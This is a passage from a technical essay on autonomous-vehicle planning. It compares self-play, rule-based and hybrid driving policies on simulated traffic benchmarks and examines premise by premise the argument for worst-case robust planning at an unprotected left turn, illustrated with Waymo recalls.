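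PDM cannot change lanes, so it queues behind slow cars. It reached its goal in only 9% of runs with cautious traffic, compared with 31% among the self-play cars. The recorded scenes last nine seconds, so there is little time to pass. The self-play policy can change lanes, but it also reached its goal less often with cautious traffic, and it caused slightly more collisions than with aggressive traffic. It had probably learned to expect other cars to clear the road quickly.

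In BehaviorBench, the drivers who hurt the AV's performance most are often those who wait too long, rather than the reckless drivers a designer would naturally list first. If the AV's planner also responds to uncertainty by waiting, the two cars will end up in a deadlock.

### Why the hybrid does better

At every step, the hybrid runs PDM first. PDM assumes that other cars will hold their speed for the next 4 seconds, generates 15 candidate paths at different speeds, and scores them for safety, progress and comfort. If any path is acceptable, the AV follows the best one. If none is, the planner simulates the self-play policy's eight most likely actions for one second each, and the AV takes the one with the best score.

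The rule-based part keeps the car safe in ordinary traffic, and the learned part takes over in negotiations that PDM can't resolve. The simulation also catches actions that would work only with copies of the policy. With IDM traffic, the hybrid caused collisions in 0.8% of runs instead of 4.0%, and with replayed traffic in 11.5% instead of 21.2%. It scored highest with seven of the eight kinds of traffic, and did best with all eight in a second set of 1,000 randomly chosen scenes.

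With cautious traffic, the hybrid scored 39 and the self-play policy 40, a tie given the variation between training runs. The hybrid caused fewer collisions there but reached its goal in only 60% of runs, compared with 70% for the self-play policy. One likely reason is that its forecasts are fixed, as in predict-then-plan. Distelzweig and colleagues found that scores in the interactive scenes fell gradually as they extended the simulated look-ahead beyond one second. They attribute this to the assumption that other cars won't respond, which makes the AV too cautious.

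### Half an hour of human driving

If self-play has many possible conventions, a small amount of human data might be enough to pick the right one. Cornelisse and colleagues tried this in June 2026, in two steps:

1. They trained a small network to imitate 30 minutes of driving from Waymo's recordings. The data came from the self-driving cars that made the recordings, and the paper counts it as human driving.
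2. They trained a new policy by self-play for 20 billion steps, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They also penalised the policy for differing from the imitator, using λ times the KL divergence between the two networks' action probabilities.

The second step took about 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The policies were then tested on 10,000 new scenes with replayed traffic. A run succeeded if the car reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road.

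| Training | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| With 10 minutes of driving data | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| With 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| With 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| With 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| Imitation of 52 days of data | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Training with half an hour of human data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, but the car left the road more than twice as often, so the success rate hardly changed. The remaining collisions were milder. The impact changed a car's speed by more than 15 mph in 23% of the 213 collisions without human data and 2% of the 62 with it. The policy trained with human data also took longer to finish a scene (6.4 seconds on average instead of 3.8), left bigger gaps and yielded more at junctions.

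The left-turn calculation suggests why a small amount of data can have a large effect. Near the unstable balance, a slight push decides which convention the whole population learns through self-play, so the data only has to show which convention people favor. Cornelisse and colleagues don't claim to know the mechanism, and they list the method's sensitivity to the imitator among the open questions.

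Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACER*, anchored self-play to a much larger imitation model trained on a large collection of recorded driving. Their policies came closer to human driving on a standard measure of realism, scoring 0.741 against 0.710 for plain self-play, and stayed much nearer to the recorded paths. *TerraZero* argues that this anchoring ties the policy to the situations in the recordings and limits what it can discover beyond them. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), which uses self-play to adapt policies to cities they haven't seen, also describes keeping policies close to human behaviour as a key challenge for self-play.

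As in the NAVSIM benchmark, the replayed drivers in these tests do not react, so a driver who proceeded in the recording will drive into an AV already across the lane. The 0.7% therefore measures how well the policy avoids people who ignore it. It can't show whether a person would make room when the AV creeps forward, or take advantage of an AV that hesitates. In the 200 hardest scenes, at-fault collisions rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%, although some occurred because a replayed car cut in without warning.

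In the same study, policies trained directly against replayed traffic, which never reacts to them, learned little about driving among drivers who do react. They caused collisions in only 0.2% to 0.3% of scenes when tested on replayed traffic, a lower rate than any policy in the table, but in 0.8% to 1.2% of scenes when they drove among copies of themselves.

### Retrying failures in another style

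Adding cars that run the policy to its training traffic does not guarantee a better policy. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy that was the only learner in its traffic with a self-play version that also controlled up to ten other cars, alongside four IDM cars. On average over six tests, the two did about equally well, although the self-play version had trained for twice as many updates.

*CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a reward-conditioned policy already trained for 100 billion steps and examines its remaining failures in BehaviorBench's interactive scenes. The policy caused a collision in 3.8% of runs but ran out of time in 23%, usually because it kept yielding. Another billion steps of ordinary self-play raised its average score only from 58.5 to 58.7.

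Their method spends the same billion steps on the failures:

1. When a car fails, go back to an earlier moment at which the policy still rated its prospects fairly well.
2. Replay the scene from there in five driving styles, from cautious to aggressive, with the other cars free to react.
3. Keep a retry only if the car reaches its goal and no other vehicle has a crash that it would otherwise have avoided, or has one sooner.
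4. Repeat the successful retry with fresh randomness, and discard it if it fails.
5. Train the policy to act that way in its normal style.

The average score rose to 66.6, and the policy completed 46% of the runs that had previously timed out, compared with 5% after ordinary self-play. The gains over ordinary self-play were largest with replayed, IDM and SMART traffic, none of which had been used in training. Retrying without changing style achieved almost nothing, so the benefit came from trying different driving rather than from more practice. The third step is also one of the few in this literature that doesn't count a planner's gains if they leave another driver worse off.

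Changing the AV's own driving style made a large difference even without any of this. When Wei and colleagues set the original policy to aggressive, its score rose from 58.5 to 69.9 and its at-fault collisions rose from 3.8% to 4.4%. In simulations by Sarkar and colleagues, whether the turning car cleared the intersection also depended mostly on its own tolerance for risk.

### Which policies are robust to a population

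A policy that is robust to a population should do well with drivers it hasn't trained with, and its worst result matters as much as its average. BehaviorBench lets researchers calculate the worst and average results over the eight kinds of traffic in the interactive scenes. Wei and colleagues used the same scoring software, so their results belong in the same table.

| Planner | Average score | Lowest score | Traffic with the lowest score |
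|---|---|---|---|
| PDM | 20 | 8 | Cautious |
| Simple self-play | 45 | 37 | Replayed |
| Hybrid of PDM and self-play | 54 | 39 | Cautious |
| Reward-conditioned self-play | 59 | 49 | IDM |
| The same policy after CounterPlay | 67 | 57 | Cautious |

The simple self-play policy is robust only to its own population. The hybrid policy does far better on average but hardly better in the worst case, so a designer who followed the worst-case rule would have little reason to prefer it.

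Reward conditioning improves both figures, but part of the improvement comes from tidier driving, which raises the score. The conditioned policy completes about 68% of its runs, compared with about 77% for the simple one. With IDM traffic, BehaviorBench found that a conditioned policy caused collisions in 3.7% of runs, nearly the same as the simple policy's 4.0%. The conditioned policy's training population didn't include IDM drivers, and varying the reward weights did not compensate for their absence.

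The policy also does badly with some of the types of driver it trained against. The aggressive, normal and cautious traffic all comes from the network that Wei and colleagues started with, yet the policy scored 68 with aggressive drivers and only 49 with cautious ones. Cautious traffic is therefore difficult even for a policy that has trained against it.

The Gigaflow policy has the strongest case for being robust to a population of drivers, because it trained among inattentive and erratic drivers and drivers with varied rewards, and it did well in three simulators it hadn't trained in. But the traffic in those simulators was rule-based, and no published test has run the policy against BehaviorBench's eight driver types. The conditioned policies that were tested against those types had a tenth as much training as Gigaflow, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that many of Gigaflow's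 difficult skills appeared only after the first tenth of its training.

For policies trained with a little human data, there is good evidence of performance with only one kind of unfamiliar driver, the kind who doesn't react to the policy's car. Wei and colleagues adapted the idea by adding human data late in training. In the interactive scenes, the average score stayed at 58.7, the same as after ordinary self-play, and the score with IDM traffic fell from 49 to 45. In the randomly chosen scenes, the average rose by about 3 points. The human data may have come too late to change the conventions the policy had already formed.

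None of the eight kinds of traffic contains a driver who has learned from experience how AVs behave. To include such drivers in training, researchers would have to let some simulated drivers learn to exploit the AV while it is still learning to drive.

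## The argument for robust planning, premise by premise

In the 2021 simulations, the robust planner behaved almost exactly like a level-1 planner, so the case for planning against the worst driver type rests more on argument than on experiment. The argument has five premises:

1. Drivers differ in ways that change what the AV should do.
2. The AV cannot learn a driver's type before it has to act.
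3. The set of types the AV considers contains the driver it is facing.
4. A collision costs far more than a delay.
5. Drivers will not change how they treat the AV because it is cautious.

If all five premises hold, the AV should evaluate each action against every driver type it has not ruled out, instead of planning for one assumed type. It should also weight collisions heavily.

An expected-payoff planner already does that, so the five premises do not single out the worst-case rule. Justifying that rule requires a sixth premise, that the AV has no reliable frequencies for the driver types. This premise is only partly true, because designers often have a rough range for those frequencies, which is enough for a distributionally robust planner.

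### Differences that change the AV's choice

Drivers can differ a great deal without the difference changing what the AV should do. Take the population of 50% courteous drivers, 40% firm drivers (who yield only to an AV that has committed to the turn) and 10% who never yield. An AV that can't tell them apart does best by creeping, which is worth 1 point on average. An AV that always knew the driver's type would go in front of the courteous and firm drivers and wait for the rest, which is worth 9. The whole gain comes from identifying the 10% who never yield. Telling courteous drivers from firm ones adds nothing more, because the AV should go in front of both.

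Much of the apparent difference between drivers may come from differences in their situations. At the Waterloo intersection, how well a model fitted a driver depended far more on the car's position than on the choice of model. A planner with a good enough model of the situation might not need driver types.

But people also differ when the situation is the same. In the car-following experiment, everyone followed a car that repeated the same speed programme, and three quarters of the remaining variation was between drivers. A type also doesn't have to be permanent. For planning the turn, it is enough that a driver is impatient for the five seconds it takes. The first premise is the least doubtful of the five, although it doesn't matter for the large share of driving that involves little negotiation.

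### Finding out in time

Probing only partly undermines the second premise. Creeping forward separates courteous drivers from the others, but firm drivers and drivers who never yield both drive past a creeping AV. The AV could tell these two types apart only by committing to the turn. If a driver holds their speed, the AV can infer an 80% chance that they are firm and a 20% chance that they never yield. Going then has an expected value of −12, so the AV waits, although four out of five of these drivers would have let it through if it had gone.

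Real drivers probably reveal more than this. A firm driver may lift off the accelerator slightly or move a foot to the brake. A fleet could also remember cars it has met before, although a different person may be driving next time. The second premise therefore fails for many drivers, and a planner that rules out types can use this information. The premise still holds for drivers who behave alike until the AV commits, and those are the drivers with whom a mistake ends in a crash.

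### When the real driver is not on the list

The third premise is the weakest. Suppose the designers list only courteous and firm drivers, but the AV meets one who never yields. The planner correctly calculates that the worst outcome of Go against the listed types is 10 points, so the AV turns without waiting for evidence about the other driver, and the cars collide.

A driver may also behave in a way that contradicts every listed type, which leaves the planner with an empty set of types. By convention, the minimum over an empty set is infinity, so Go, Creep and Wait all tie for best, and the AV's choice depends on how the programmer broke ties. The designers have to add a fallback, such as plain maximin. Behind the stop line, that fallback makes the AV wait. In the middle of the junction, the AV may have no safe action, because stopping there can be as bad as going on.

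A November 2026 recall shows how a person can fall outside the expected categories. Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars because they might not stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly obstructed the officer. There is no public sign that Waymo's planner uses driver types, so the recall is not evidence about robust planning. But an officer who steps behind a van still controls the junction, and a list of driver types would probably not include that officer.

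No list will ever be complete. Waymo's cars keep meeting situations they have "no script to handle", in the words of The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). An operator can avoid some of these situations by restricting where its cars drive. Rivers reports that after 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 9, Waymo kept its cars off all freeways as an interim remedy.

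The third premise is also stronger than the argument needs. The worst-case guarantee holds if, for the action a* that the AV takes, some type still on the list is at least as bad as the real driver θ′:

U(a*, θ′) ≥ min_{θ in B(h)} U(a*, θ),

where U is the AV's average payoff and B(h) is the set of types still possible. On the left turn, the type that never yields covers a distracted driver, an ambulance driver and a driver whose brakes have failed, because all of them proceed. The AV doesn't need to know why. A short list with a few bad drivers on it can therefore cover many people whom the designers never thought of.

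The AV loses that protection if it mistakenly discards the bad type, for instance because a distracted driver eases off the accelerator for a second. The rule for discarding types is therefore as important as the list of types.

### How wrong the list can be

Small errors in describing each driver type seem to do little harm. Mu, Zhang and Park (2026), in *Multi-agent DRL-based Lane-Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic*, trained connected AVs to change lanes on a simulated highway so that they could form platoons, groups of cars that follow one another closely. The simulated humans were a mixture of conservative, normal and aggressive drivers, who followed IDM and a companion formula for lane changes. The researchers then froze the policy and shifted every human driver's parameters by 5% or 10%, making the drivers either calmer or more aggressive.

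Over 100 runs per shift, the share of AVs in platoons, the average speed and the road capacity all changed by well under 5%. The number of lane changes varied by at most about 4%, and the researchers attribute these variations to sampling noise.

The test was mild. Making a normal driver 10% more aggressive shortens its time gap from 1.5 seconds to 1.35, and the policy had already trained with aggressive drivers who keep 1.0. Most of the shifted drivers were therefore still within the range it had trained on, and all of them followed the same formulas. By contrast, a self-play policy in BehaviorBench caused at least seven times as many collisions in other kinds of traffic as among copies of itself.

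A theoretical result helps explain why a missing type is worse than an inaccurate one. Wang, Fang and Zhang (2025), in *Heterogeneous Decision Making in Mixed Traffic*, studied an AV that plans several steps ahead around a boundedly rational human, meaning one who looks only a short way ahead and chooses imperfectly. The AV's prediction of each human action is off by a random amount with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The researchers put an upper limit on the AV's regret, which is how much worse it does than it would with the best possible policy. In that limit, the error l steps ahead contributes in proportion to

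√(n²μ² + nσ²d), with n = l(l + 1)/2,

where d is the number of quantities that describe the situation. If the errors are purely random (μ = 0), this is 7.4 times as large at step 10 as at step 1. If they are purely systematic (σ = 0), it is 55 times as large. An AV that expects a driver to yield, and meets one who never does, is wrong in the same direction at every step, so its errors are of the systematic kind.

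In this model, looking further ahead helps at first, because the AV relies less on a rough estimate of what happens beyond its horizon. Past some point it hurts, because prediction errors build up. In a numerical example, halving the average prediction error cut regret from about 4,000 to 1,800. The paper reports this as a 30% fall, but it is about 55%. Halving the error in the rough estimate made almost no difference.

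The model has no driver types, so applying it to a missing type is only an inference. It does suggest replanning often and relying less on the later part of a plan. That is hard on a left turn, because the AV has to commit to about five seconds of driving at once.

### What a collision costs

Let C be the number of points the AV loses in a crash, which has been 100 so far, and let q be the share of drivers who yield. Going is worth 10q − C(1 − q). Going beats waiting when C is below 10q/(1 − q), and it beats creeping when C is below 4/(1 − q).

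| Share of drivers who yield | Go beats Wait if a crash loses less than | Go beats Creep if a crash loses less than |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 40 |
| 99% | 990 | 400 |
| 99.9% | 9,990 | 4,000 |
| 99.9999% | about 10 million | 4 million |

If the 10 points for completing the turn stand for ten seconds saved, and a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, then 10 points are worth about 5.6 cents. A real crash costing $50,000 would then lose about 9 million points, and the AV should go only if fewer than one driver in 2.25 million would refuse to yield. To be 95% confident of that, its designers would have to see about 6.7 million comparable drivers yield with no refusals.

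These numbers are the best support for the sixth premise. The worse a crash would be, the more precisely the AV needs to know how rare the worst drivers are, and at realistic levels of severity nobody can measure that frequency precisely enough. An AV in this position should wait for a gap, as most people do on a left turn.

The crash cost C doesn't affect the choice between creeping and waiting, because a creeping AV never crashes in the payoff table. That assumption makes creeping look safer than it is. If one in a thousand of the drivers who proceed clipped the front of the AV, and C were 100,000, waiting would be the best choice unless more than about 94.5% of drivers yielded.

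### Hesitation has risks too

The fourth premise compares a collision with a delay, but hesitating can also cause collisions. The Cruise car in the 2022 recall braked hard in the middle of its left turn, and an oncoming car struck it. A car that starts to turn and then stops may surprise the driver behind, who was watching the same gap.

Stopped cars also block other people. During a blackout in San Francisco, Waymo had to take its cars off the road because they couldn't cope without working traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo said it knew of two cars that first responders had disengaged and moved by hand at the peak of the outage. Unnecessary hesitation is hard to count because, as Waymo also noted, nobody can be certain that a stopped car needed remote help to continue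 unless experts review the stoppage.

A queue behind the AV raises the value of completing the turn. If nine cars are waiting and their time counts as much as the AV's, completing the turn is worth 100 points instead of 10, and every threshold in the Go-against-Wait column rises tenfold.

For the collisions, let w be the probability that waiting leads to a crash, and K the loss from that crash. Going is then better than waiting when

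C(1 − q) < 10q + wK.

Suppose C is a million, a rear-end collision is a tenth as bad, and the risk of one from waiting is 1 in 10,000. Then wK is 10, as much as the turn is worth, and the share of refusals that the AV should accept doubles from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50,000. If the risk from waiting were 1 in 100,000, the share would rise by only 10%.

While the AV is behind the stop line, w is probably small and the fourth premise holds. Once the AV is in the junction, stopping may be nearly as dangerous as continuing, and the premise no longer favours stopping.

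A worst-case planner that lists types only for the oncoming driver leaves all of this out. To include it, the designers would have to add types for the driver behind, such as one who follows too closely, and compare the worst outcome of stopping with the worst outcome of going.

The safety record of deployed robotaxis suggests that their caution doesn't make them crash more often. Rivers reports Waymo's claim that its cars are in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. But that figure leaves out crashes between other cars that swerve or brake because a robotaxi has stopped.

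### Drivers who learn that the AV waits

The oncoming driver has a reason to take advantage of a cautious AV. In the Bayesian version of the left turn, a driver does better to proceed if they think the AV has less than a 1 in 11 chance of turning. A robust AV never turns in front of a driver who might refuse to yield. A driver who works this out can treat that chance as zero and hold their speed.

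The AV has no good way to discourage this. Creeping lowers the driver's payoff from 10 to 5, which is still more than the driver gets by yielding. To make yielding the better choice, the AV would have to turn in front of more than one in eleven of the drivers who hold their speed, and the fourth premise rules that out.

The AV then waits longer. If 90% of oncoming drivers slow down enough for the AV to rule out the worst type, it waits for 1.1 cars on average before it can go. If that share falls to 40%, it waits for 2.5 cars, and at 10% it waits for ten. With a car every six seconds, ten cars take a minute.

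An expected-payoff planner also does worse over time, because the driver frequencies it uses go out of date. Suppose 90% of drivers yield when a fleet launches, and each month 5% of those who still yield stop doing so. After 16 months fewer than 40% yield, and a planner that still uses the launch figure creeps forward when it should wait.

Both *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* and *Pride and Prejudice* warn of this kind of exploitation. Robotaxis are also easy to recognise, so drivers can more easily treat them differently. Data on how often drivers in one city yield to robotaxis from year to year would settle the question. Operators are best placed to collect it, since their cars observe the traffic around them.

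Exploitation is less harmful in the left turn than it looks, because the oncoming driver has priority. A driver who keeps going in front of a waiting AV is only doing what the law allows, and the AV loses no more than a patient human would. Exploitation does more damage when the AV has priority. If people learn that they can turn across its path because it will always brake, the AV is delayed when it has the right to go, and each hard stop adds to the risk of a rear-end collision.

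Operators could respond by making their cars more assertive, but Waymo's experience with school buses shows that this can go wrong. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, describes robotaxis that stopped for a school bus and then moved off while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. According to the filing, Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses, and this feature apparently helped to make them go too early. In November 2026 the regulator began examining whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed it, according to Claims Journal.

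Deployed robotaxis are not always cautious. In California, police officers sometimes slow a freeway by weaving across all its lanes with their lights on. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes a Waymo car that tried to drive past such a roadblock, and the police had to hold it back. Hogan argues that other drivers would have followed the police car's lead without knowing any rule about it, because driving is partly a social behaviour. Drivers who see a robotaxi push ahead in the wrong place learn something different from drivers who see one always wait, so people probably draw mixed lessons from real robotaxis.

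### What equilibrium and level-k planners need

Equilibrium and level-k planning, the two main alternatives to robust planning, rely on some of the same premises, often in a stricter form. The table describes the basic version of each method.

| Premise | Equilibrium planner | Level-k planner |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers differ | Not needed, since it assumes one set of payoffs | Allows different levels, but plans for one |
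| The AV can't know the type in time | Needs the opposite for the human's payoffs | Needs the opposite for the human's level |
| The real driver is on the list | Needed, with one driver on the list | Needed, with one driver on the list |
| A collision costs far more than a delay | Has almost no effect on the plan | Has almost no effect on the plan |
| Drivers don't adapt to caution | Needed | Needed |

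The crash penalty has so little effect on these planners because they predict the human's action with certainty. A level-2 AV predicts that the oncoming driver will yield, so it values Go at 10 points whether a crash would lose 100 points or a million. An equilibrium planner that has settled on Go/Yield does the same. Modeling the human's choices as noisy, as in quantal response, makes the crash penalty affect the calculation again.

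If drivers learn that AVs wait, they stop yielding. An equilibrium or level-k AV that still expects them to yield will turn in front of them and crash, whereas a robust AV with a never-yielding driver on its list of types will only be late. All three planners can crash if the real driver is missing from the list and planning for the listed types doesn't also protect against that driver.
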